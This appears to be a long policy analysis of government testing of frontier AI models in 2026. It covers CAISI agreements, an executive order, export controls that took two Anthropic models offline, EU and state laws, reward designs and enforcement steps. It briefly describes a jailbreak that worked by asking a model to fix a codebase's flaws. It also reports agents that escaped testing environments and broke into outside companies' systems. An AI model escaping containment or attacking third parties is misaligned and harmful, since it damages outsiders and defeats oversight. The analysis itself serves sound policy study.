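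The agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before and after its public release. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do and not just how often it refuses. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST mentions no minimum period of access and no power to delay a release after a bad result.

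Meta had no such agreement in late June 2026, when the White House was urging it to sign one, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). It is unclear whether Meta has signed since.

CAISI's budget is $15 million. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, considers this too little to assess models systematically and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. By comparison, NIH's pediatric drug program had $25 million a year around 2010. An AI evaluation needs no patients and may cost much less than a trial, so CAISI can probably run more tests for the same money. But developers release new models every few months, and each one needs to be tested.

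The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also tests models by agreement and cannot compel developers to provide them. It has reported funding of about £66 million a year, several times CAISI's.

Both governments tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the governments, several private organizations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at launch that it did not think any developer could prevent every narrower jailbreak.

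### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its testing provisions, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deal only with hacking ability, and they work as follows:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
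3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners."
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to trusted partners, which would normally come before the public release. Carvao quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, as saying that reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks," which is not far from the order's limit. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation objected more broadly to testing before release, warning that innovation would slow to the pace of Washington.

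The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorizes a mandatory license, clearance or permit for releasing a model. Agencies therefore cannot use the section to build a licensing system, but the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws.

The administration had finished designing the tests by August 3, but a White House official would not immediately say what they measured or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The order made the benchmark classified but did not require the government to keep the rest of the framework private. Still, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. The White House had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for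 testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies outside the process therefore could not prepare for the tests or judge their quality.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, because they do not depend on developers for money. This would make errors easier to catch but would not by itself make any results public.

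### How two Anthropic models went offline

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a different power, export control, to direct Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

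Export controls usually restrict what a company may send abroad, but US rules can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of these controls on frontier models.

The government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said the jailbreak exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without one. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government released no evidence that would allow the public to check the company's account.

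Sexton, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that another company found the jailbreak and told officials who had not been involved in the earlier testing. According to the newspaper's headline, talks with Amazon's chief executive triggered the crackdown. If that is right, the decision did not result from the government's own evaluations.

Fable returned after some weeks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Fable had new guardrails and passed requests to weaker models more often. According to Sexton, the administration did not explain why it had lifted the controls or what had made the model safe enough. Cato adds that OpenAI also delayed the rollout of ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

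Cato calls the outcome "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that companies refusing the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The episode shows that the government can take a model off the market without a licensing law, but it is poor evidence about what happens to companies that refuse testing, because Anthropic had cooperated. That cooperation gave the company no protection, which is more troubling for a voluntary program. By contrast, a drug sponsor that cooperates earns its six months of exclusivity whatever the studies find. FDA can withdraw a drug it finds unsafe, but it must normally give the sponsor notice and a chance for a hearing first.

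The critics have different views on regulation, but they broadly want binding rules to replace the informal system. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Sexton wants mandatory vetting. Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI models, but it considers the informal system worse in some ways and wants Congress to write rules that limit what officials can do. Several bills before Congress would set up a formal process, but none had become law by early December 2026.

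### The September accord

The administration's next step was also voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, submit to independent audits and have an independent board committee review their progress. The commitment has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding."

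Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the document a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

One thing missing was a timetable, and the companies agreed to one in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates:

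| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

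The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even deferred pediatric studies have due dates, and sponsors miss most of them. A deadline for hiring an auditor is easy to meet, and meeting it is little evidence that anyone has examined a model.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to test. The duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods and document the work. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

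These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it did not delay these duties.

A fine can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, 30 times the most that FDA can seek in one proceeding over a late pediatric study. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

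Like PREA's requirement for new drugs, the European duty to evaluate models applies from the start, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before release. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must still evaluate their models. The Act generally does not require developers to publish the results, though they must keep documentation that the Commission can demand.

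California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

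California does not require any particular test, but it prohibits a large developer from skipping a test it promised in its own framework. This lets the state enforce what used to be a voluntary commitment, but a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The law still goes further than FDA's 1994 labeling rule, which a sponsor could satisfy with a disclaimer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, with a separate state office to oversee developers.

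| | Duty to test | Duty to publish results |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Generally no, but the Commission can demand documentation |
| California | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Yes, in summary |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| US executive order | No | No |

China also requires some testing before release. Carvao explains that providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out security assessments and register their algorithms with the government. China's system is closely tied to censorship, so it is a doubtful model for safety testing elsewhere, but it shows that a government can require companies to assess an AI service before offering it to the public.

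### Have voluntary measures failed?

When FDA decided in the late 1990s that voluntary pediatric testing had failed, it could cite counts of unfinished studies and of new drugs without pediatric labeling. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for frontier models. The available evidence concerns how many models testers examine, how good the tests are, whether testing happens before release, and whether the results are made public.

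Test coverage looks better for AI models than it did for drugs. At least five leading US developers have worked with CAISI, and nothing suggests that they decline most testing requests, as drug sponsors did. But a company with an agreement may not submit every model, and the figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret without the number of models that went untested. CAISI has announced no agreement with a Chinese developer, although some of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese.

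Participation can also shrink. In 2023, seven companies promised to test their AI systems before release, among other safety commitments listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the 2026 accord. Both may still test their models thoroughly, but a voluntary system gives the government no recourse when a company stays out.

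The evidence on the quality of these tests is mixed. Testers who can use a model without its safeguards can learn things that outsiders cannot, and working with CAISI helped Anthropic and OpenAI fix flaws. Fable's testers had reported only that they found no universal jailbreak, so the jailbreak that another company later found does not prove that their tests were poor. More broadly, evaluations of any kind may not predict well how a model behaves in ordinary use.

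Some tests have caused harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident. Both companies disclosed the incidents, which counts in favor of voluntary reporting. But they had relied on their own judgment about whether the tests were safe to run, and their mistakes harmed outsiders.

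AI developers compare best with drug companies on timing. Doctors often prescribed a drug to children for years before anyone studied it in them, whereas CAISI has tested models that nobody outside the developer was yet using. But Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its first safety report on the model. Google called this early version experimental and may have run the tests before releasing it, but users could not see the results when they started using the model. As the Hugging Face incident showed, a model can also do damage before its release, while its developer is still testing it.

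Companies' record is weakest on publication. Researchers who scored companies' public conduct against the 2023 White House commitments found large differences among them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had the highest scores, each at least 60 percent. The average score across all the companies for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to copy a model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Two of those 11, Meta and Nvidia, signed the new accord in 2026.

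A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protections, but a company might have good security that it prefers not to describe. The same uncertainty affects all the 2023 commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept them. The auditors promised for 2026 could reduce this uncertainty, but the announced deadlines don't include one for publishing an audit.

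The case that voluntary testing has failed is therefore weaker for AI than it was for pediatric drugs, partly because AI developers cooperate more and partly because much of the evidence is secret. FDA was able to judge its 1994 rule by counting the filings that improved a label. A public list of frontier models, with the date of each release and of any outside evaluation before it, would allow a similar count for AI without requiring new tests. Part of the list could come from the reports California now requires at release, in which large developers must describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

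## What could serve as the reward for AI developers

Pediatric exclusivity is valuable to most sponsors, the FDA can withhold it from a company that declines a study, and Congress does not have to fund it. No obvious reward for AI testing has all three advantages.

### Why extra patent life would do little

A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a generic drug, so the government can delay the generic for six months. An AI developer's competitors need no approval to release their models, and they build their own rather than waiting for a protection to expire so they can copy one. A longer protection would therefore not delay them.

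Developers also rely less on patents than drug companies do. They can keep their training methods and model weights secret, whereas a patent application must explain how the invention works. Their lead also comes from computing power, data and how quickly they release new models. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, but a developer may replace a model within months, so a six-month extension would protect a product that people had long since stopped using.

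To give an AI developer the same reward that drug companies get, a government would have to stop the developer's rivals from releasing comparable models for six months. This would be very valuable to the developer, but it would keep useful models from the public and penalize rivals that had tested theirs just as carefully.

### Six other rewards

| Reward | Who pays | Can the government withhold it from a developer that refuses testing? | Does it grow with the model's importance? |
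|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | People the model harms, who recover less | Yes, if testing is a condition | It grows with the harm the model could do |
| Preference in government purchasing | Taxpayers, if agencies get a worse deal | Yes | Only with government sales |
| Faster review or export permission | Agencies, in staff time | Yes | Yes, because delay costs more |
| Relief from state laws | People whom those laws protect | Only if untested developers get no relief | Not much |
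| Tax credits or computing time | Taxpayers | Yes | No |
| Public certification | Customers, through higher prices | Yes | Yes, if customers value it |

### Protection from lawsuits

Most actual proposals involve liability. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), comes closest to offering a reward for government testing. It would shield developers from liability for "critical harms," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

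A developer would lose the liability shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Otherwise, it could qualify by publishing and following its own safety protocol and publishing a report on each new model. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice, or sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

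A developer could therefore refuse federal testing and still get the shield. Even a developer that signed an agreement could get the shield before the agency finished an evaluation. Several companies already have agreements with CAISI that might qualify with few changes, so Illinois could be rewarding them for what they already do.

OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB3444, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Anthropic took a different position. Elena Gurevich, an attorney quoted by PPC Land, objected that the bill reduced liability to "compliance rituals." The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026 without a floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

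Connecticut's reward is much smaller. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes a pilot program from October 2027 to March 2031 in which the state may approve up to five private organizations to verify AI models. If someone sues over an injury or property damage of a kind the verification covered, the developer can present the verification as evidence, but not against the attorney general or a state agency. Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) announces the signing of a law with an earlier version of the pilot. By then, the legislature had already passed the replacement described here.

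The RISE Act of 2025, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect developers from liability for errors that an AI product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model and how it should behave. The bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, says in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that this is not "blanket immunity." But a developer could meet the disclosure requirement without letting any outsider test the model.

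Protection from lawsuits is worth only as much as the developer would otherwise expect to pay. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that victims can seldom prove negligence because the evidence is inside the developer's labs. If so, developers have little to fear from lawsuits under current law, and protection is a weak reward. It would be worth far more under a law that made developers pay for harm regardless of fault.

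The larger problem is that a liability shield is worth most to the developer with the most dangerous model, and it could weaken developers' reasons to make their models safe. Pediatric exclusivity overpaid the makers of best-selling drugs, but it did not weaken their reasons to make those drugs safe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, describes liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop for the framework's other requirements.

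### Purchasing, exports and state laws

The government can easily favor tested models when it buys AI for its own use. It already does something similar with cloud services, which generally need a standard security assessment called FedRAMP before federal agencies use them. No major AI bill appears to offer a purchasing preference in return for frontier safety testing. Such a preference would matter little to a developer that sells mostly to consumers, and if few developers qualified, agencies might have to pay more or accept a worse product.

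Faster review can be a reward only where companies would otherwise have to wait. FDA rewards some companies that develop drugs for rare childhood diseases with a voucher for faster review of another drug, but US developers of frontier models have no review to wait for.

Export permission is a more promising reward, because the government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 even though the company had cooperated with government testers. The government could promise cooperating developers notice and a hearing before it restricts a tested model, except in emergencies. This would require little of the government and would be worth most to developers whose models earn the most. The government does not seem to be offering such a promise.

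Relief from state laws has more political support. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would for three years override state laws on developing AI models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms.

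The override would give every developer the same relief, whether or not it agreed to an evaluation, so it would not reward any individual company for testing. Congress might trade the override for a testing requirement, but that would be a bargain with the industry as a whole, and the requirement alone would have to make each company test.

Congress could instead exempt developers from state AI laws only if their models have undergone safety evaluations. For now, the exemption might not be worth much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that most state bills that became law are modest and mirror what the industry already does. A developer would gain more from protection against stricter laws that states might pass later.

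### Certificates and public money

California considered a legal reward for certification and then dropped it. The first version of a bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers an affirmative defense against some lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the bill stalled and that Fathom, the nonprofit behind it, planned a new version with a different kind of legal protection.

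The version analyzed in July 2026 in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) had no such defense. It provided for voluntary standards and stated that publishing them was not a state endorsement of any model. The governor signed the bill in September. It takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The main reward developers can expect for volunteering is a better reputation.

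A better reputation can still be profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells other businesses access to its AI. Those businesses bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for safer AI, and competition among them generally leads the company to invest more in safety. Fathom likewise calls the legal benefit in Connecticut's pilot a "meaningful market incentive."

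This incentive is weakest for the dangers that matter most in frontier testing. A bank has good reason to pay extra for a model that does not leak its customers' data, but much less reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger make a biological weapon. Certificates also need credible auditors, and California business groups, commenting on a related bill, called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent."

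Tax credits and free computing time avoid these problems but cost public money. In the same economic model, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, while audits and fines need no public funds but reduce profits and might slow AI adoption. Companies can already claim a federal tax credit for research, and Congress could add one for outside safety tests. But a startup with no profits to tax might not benefit right away. Free computing time would help small developers more than the largest ones, which have plenty of their own.

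The government could also pay the testers. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the California committee summarizes, suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. This would lower the cost of a test without giving the developer anything extra. Government funding would need an appropriation from Congress, which was slow to fund studies of older drugs.

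### What a developer would weigh

A developer that cares only about profit should accept a request for testing if:

R > C + D + p × L

R is the value of the reward, C is the developer's cost of supporting the tests, and D is the profit the developer loses if the tests delay the release. The last term is the expected loss from bad findings, where p is the chance that the tests reveal a serious problem the developer would otherwise have missed, and L is the profit it would lose by dealing with the problem.

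The table applies the rule to a hypothetical developer with a new model. Many of the figures are assumptions because developers do not publish most of them.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue from the new model | $100 million a month | Assumption |
| Share left after variable costs | 50% | Li and colleagues' assumption for drugs |
| Cost of supporting the tests (C) | $5 million | Assumption |
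| Delay to the release | 30 days | Longest access period in the June 2026 executive order |
| Chance of a serious finding (p) | 10% | Assumption |
| Further delay to fix the problem | 3 months | Assumption |

Each month of delay costs the developer $50 million in profit, so D is about $50 million. L is $150 million, so the expected loss from bad findings is $15 million. The reward must be worth more than $70 million for this one model.

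Few of the candidate rewards would be worth $70 million to a developer. A liability shield would be worth that much if the developer expected a 7 percent chance of a $1 billion judgment, $1 billion being the smallest property loss that SB 3444 covers. But a developer that thought its model was that dangerous should not release it. A purchasing preference would have to bring in $140 million in extra government sales at a 50 percent profit margin. A tax credit for 20 percent of the testing cost would be worth $1 million.

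Most of the $70 million is the cost of delay. But the 30 days are a maximum, and testers could often work while the developer finished its own checks. If they caused no delay, the necessary reward would fall to $20 million. The $50 million difference, for one model, is more than three times CAISI's annual budget. Having enough government testers to avoid delays might do more to persuade developers than a generous reward. Drug sponsors could keep selling a drug already on the market while they studied it in children, so they did not have this problem with those products.

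The rule leaves out what the developer gains from testing. Finding a flaw early can prevent lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to take the model offline. If these savings exceed the costs, the developer needs no reward. This may be one reason several leading companies already give CAISI access to their models.

### When the test finds a danger

A drug company that earns exclusivity with a failed pediatric trial may lose sales for children, but it can usually keep selling the drug to adults. A frontier model often has no such separate market. If testers find that a model can help a novice make a weapon, the finding applies to the same product the developer wants to sell to everyone.

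If testers found a model to be dangerous, a liability shield or a certificate would be the wrong reward, because it would protect or recommend that model. But a reward that depended on a good result would leave the developer with the risk of a bad one, as it would have for drug companies, and would encourage the developer to look for lenient testers.

The government can still reward testing whatever the results if it keeps that reward separate from any protection for the release. A developer could earn a fixed payment or computing time once it had given testers the access they asked for and they had finished their work. The government would check only whether the testing met its terms, as FDA does with pediatric studies. Those terms should specify which version of the model the testers get, so that a developer could not earn the reward with a weaker one.

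Protection from lawsuits would depend on what the developer did about the findings. Under Connecticut's pilot, a developer cannot use its verification as evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important or failed to make a correction the verifier required. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a company could get reduced penalties for violations it found through an audit, promptly disclosed and corrected.

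SB 3444 has a weaker safeguard, since it withholds the liability shield only for intentional or reckless harm. That exception might discourage testing, because a developer that released a model after a bad test result would be easier to portray as reckless than one that had never tested for the problem.

The same principle can apply to testers. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would require large developers to hire outside auditors every year and forbid them to make the auditors' pay depend on the results.

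A fixed payment would not protect the developer from the loss that follows a bad result. In the example above, the developer would still lose $150 million in profit while it fixed the problem. The public has little reason to cover that loss, because the developer has no good claim to profits from selling a model with a serious undiscovered danger. But if nobody covers it, some developers will decline the test.

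### Paying companies for basic care

The main objection to any of these rewards is that the maker of a dangerous product should test it at its own expense. Under another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), one factor in deciding whether an AI model was defective would be how adequately its developer tested it before release. Developers would be more likely to have to pay damages if they tested badly, but would get no bonus for testing well.

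This objection is stronger for AI than it was for pediatric drugs. Drug sponsors had left most of FDA's requested studies undone before Congress offered the reward, whereas leading AI developers already accept some government testing without one. Some also support legal requirements. In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed another bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the audits begin in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, although it offers them no reward. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for mandatory testing.

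The better argument for a reward is that it could encourage developers to do more than the law requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that policymakers align companies' incentives with safety and recognize leading safety practices. A developer might earn a reward for giving testers longer access or letting them publish their full results, much as FDA's 2023 draft guidance would reserve exclusivity for sponsors that do extra work. A reward could also help while Congress is debating whether to require tests, as long as the law creating it made clear that a requirement might follow.

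Rewards could also favor the largest companies. Suppose a smaller developer earned a twentieth as much from its new model as the developer in the example, but had the same testing cost, delays and chance of a bad result. It would need a reward of about $8.3 million, or 1.7 months of the model's extra revenue, compared with 0.7 months for the larger developer. A reward proportional to revenue could therefore be enough to persuade the larger developer but too small for the smaller one. SB 3444 would add to the large companies' advantage, because its shield covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing.

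A fixed payment for each completed evaluation would give small developers a stronger incentive than large ones. A payment of $10 million could be enough to persuade a small developer to test, but it would barely matter to a large one, which can better afford to test without help. The FRONTIER Act also distinguishes developers by size. It would require ongoing outside assessment only of those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring the largest developers to test at their own expense and paying smaller ones that agreed to test.

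## Steps from a request to an order in AI testing

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the best-known theory of when regulators should move from requests to orders. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they argue that regulators should start with persuasion and get tougher only with companies that do not cooperate.

### Persuasion with penalties in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite picture enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where the regulator explains, advises and negotiates. If a company still doesn't comply, the regulator moves up to warnings, civil fines, criminal penalties and finally the loss of the company's license. If the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

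The argument comes partly from game theory. A regulator that punishes everyone wastes effort on companies that would have complied anyway, and those companies learn to do no more than the rules require. But some companies will ignore a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that cooperates first and escalates when a company refuses can win over the willing companies with little effort and still deter the others.

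The approach works only under certain conditions:

- The regulator can tell whether a company is cooperating.
- It has sanctions of increasing severity, because nobody expects it to use a drastic one over a small failure.
- Companies believe that it will escalate.
- It eases off when a company complies.

A company that cares only about profit will refuse a request if K > q × F, where K is the cost of cooperating, q is the chance that the regulator escalates, and F is what the company would then lose. The hypothetical AI developer in the previous section would give up $20 million by accepting tests that caused no delay. If it estimated the chance of escalation at 10 percent, the loss from escalation would have to exceed $200 million for it to cooperate.

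FDA's trouble with drugs already on sale fits this account. Until 2026, the agency had few options between a public letter and a court seizure, and the chance of a seizure was close to zero. The US government had a similar gap in June 2026, when it went from testing Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's cooperation to issuing a directive that took the model offline.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black object in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that climbing the pyramid step by step may not suit potentially catastrophic risks, where a regulator may have to start near the top. Braithwaite has defended starting with dialogue even for dangers as serious as an unsafe nuclear plant, but he treats this only as a presumption that compelling reasons can override.

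An AI law could treat missing information differently from evidence of danger. The government usually has time to request an important test that nobody has run, but it should be able to stop a model without asking first if there is good evidence that the model is about to cause a disaster.

### Asking first about released models

The pediatric procedure for drugs already on sale could translate into five steps for a released AI model. CAISI would make the request, and the commerce secretary would decide whether to issue an order.

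| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence needed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A serious incident, a new ability or a gap in the developer's tests | CAISI | A stated question that existing tests do not answer | None, since the developer may decline |
| Answer | The request arrives | Developer | Reasons for any refusal | The developer can ask CAISI to change the terms |
| Testing by others | Refusal or silence | CAISI | Whether testers can answer the question without the developer | The developer can comment on the results |
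| Order | Nobody else can answer the question | Commerce secretary | A written finding that the answer could bear on a serious danger | A quick hearing, then federal court |
| Sanction | The developer misses the order's deadline | A court, at the attorney general's request | Proof that the developer did not comply | A higher court |

A request would need to be as specific as FDA's written requests. It would list the model version, the danger to be tested for, the tests, and the access that testers need, including whether they need a version with its safeguards removed. Otherwise, a developer could agree to be tested and then dispute what it had agreed to.

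If a developer refused a request, CAISI could sometimes test the model itself, either as an ordinary customer if the model had been released or by downloading it if the developer had published its weights. But only the developer can supply a version of a closed model without safeguards, so testing by others would often be a poor substitute.

To order a test, the secretary should have to show that a question about the model is unanswered, not that the model is dangerous. Otherwise, the secretary would have to show a risk before the study that could reveal it, as FDA did early on under PREA. An order to stop selling a model should require evidence of actual danger because it does more damage than an order to test it.

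To avoid a repeat of the 2002 ruling against FDA, Congress would also have to state that a voluntary request does not rule out an order.

### Testing new models from the start

PREA required pediatric studies of new drugs whether or not the company had first refused a request to do them. A similar rule for AI would make testing a condition of release. The developer would agree on a testing plan with CAISI while the model was still in training, much as drug sponsors now agree on a pediatric study plan before they apply for approval.

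CAISI could waive tests for a new version that was no more capable than one it had already examined. It could defer a test that needed data from real use, but it would set a due date and limit who could use the model until then. That limit makes sense because FDA has had problems with late studies. A developer that disagreed with a decision could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court.

It is hard to define when an updated model counts as new. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. It also applies some duties to a "substantial modification," such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, but only if the change requires a new risk assessment. This test is close to circular, and the bill leaves the criteria to regulations due 180 days after enactment.

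Congress ran into this kind of problem with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later (Khan, 2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, is a close reading of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026.

### A dated example

Suppose CAISI sends a request about a released model on March 1, 2027, and the developer refuses. The table uses short but plausible deadlines for each side. It allows 14 days for an answer, the same time the July FRONTIER Act gives developers to respond to an assessment, and 30 days for testing, the longest access period in the June 2026 executive order.

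Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The last column shows how many models a developer would release at that pace after the request.

| Day | Date | Step | New models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | CAISI sends the request | 0 |
| 14 | March 15 | The developer's answer is due | 1 |
| 21 | March 22 | CAISI decides whether others can run the test, and if not, the secretary proposes an order | 2 |
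| 28 | March 29 | The developer's objections are due | 2 |
| 35 | April 5 | The secretary issues the order | 3 |
| 42 | April 12 | The developer must give access or start paying penalties | 3 |
| 72 | May 12 | The tests end | 6 |

If the developer agreed on March 15 and gave access at once, the tests would end on April 14, four weeks sooner. Drug regulation is much slower. Under PREA's 2003 procedure, the two paths to an order for a protected drug could take 240 and 510 days. A developer releasing new models at Google's pace would release about 20 in 240 days and about 42 in 510.

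Even the fast version of the procedure would finish after the developer had released about six more models. Google's autumn pace may be exceptional, and some releases are smaller or cheaper versions that raise few new questions. Still, a procedure that starts only after release will often produce results about a model that is no longer the developer's best.

One remedy is to have an order cover updated versions of the model. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model also covers any version made by modifying its weights, unless the order provides otherwise. A testing order could work the same way, though it would still not cover a successor trained from scratch.

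The better remedy for new models is to set deadlines by counting backward from the release date, so that no time is spent waiting for a refusal. If a developer planned a release for June 1, 2027, it could notify CAISI by April 17 and give testers access by May 2. CAISI would report a week before the release, and the secretary would have that week to decide whether to intervene.

#### Daily penalties

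The size of the penalty matters differently for released and new models. The hypothetical developer would make about $1.7 million a day in extra profit from its new model. The July FRONTIER Act allows a fine of at most $1 million a day for ordinary violations, which is less than that profit and so would not persuade the developer to hold back an untested model.

The same fine could work for a released model, because the developer can keep selling it during the tests. Cooperating would cost the developer $20 million, and the fines would exceed that after 20 days. For new models, the law needs either much larger fines or a ban on releasing them untested. The July bill sets a maximum fine of $10 million a day for violating an emergency order, about six times the developer's daily profit.

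### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

#### The FRONTIER Act

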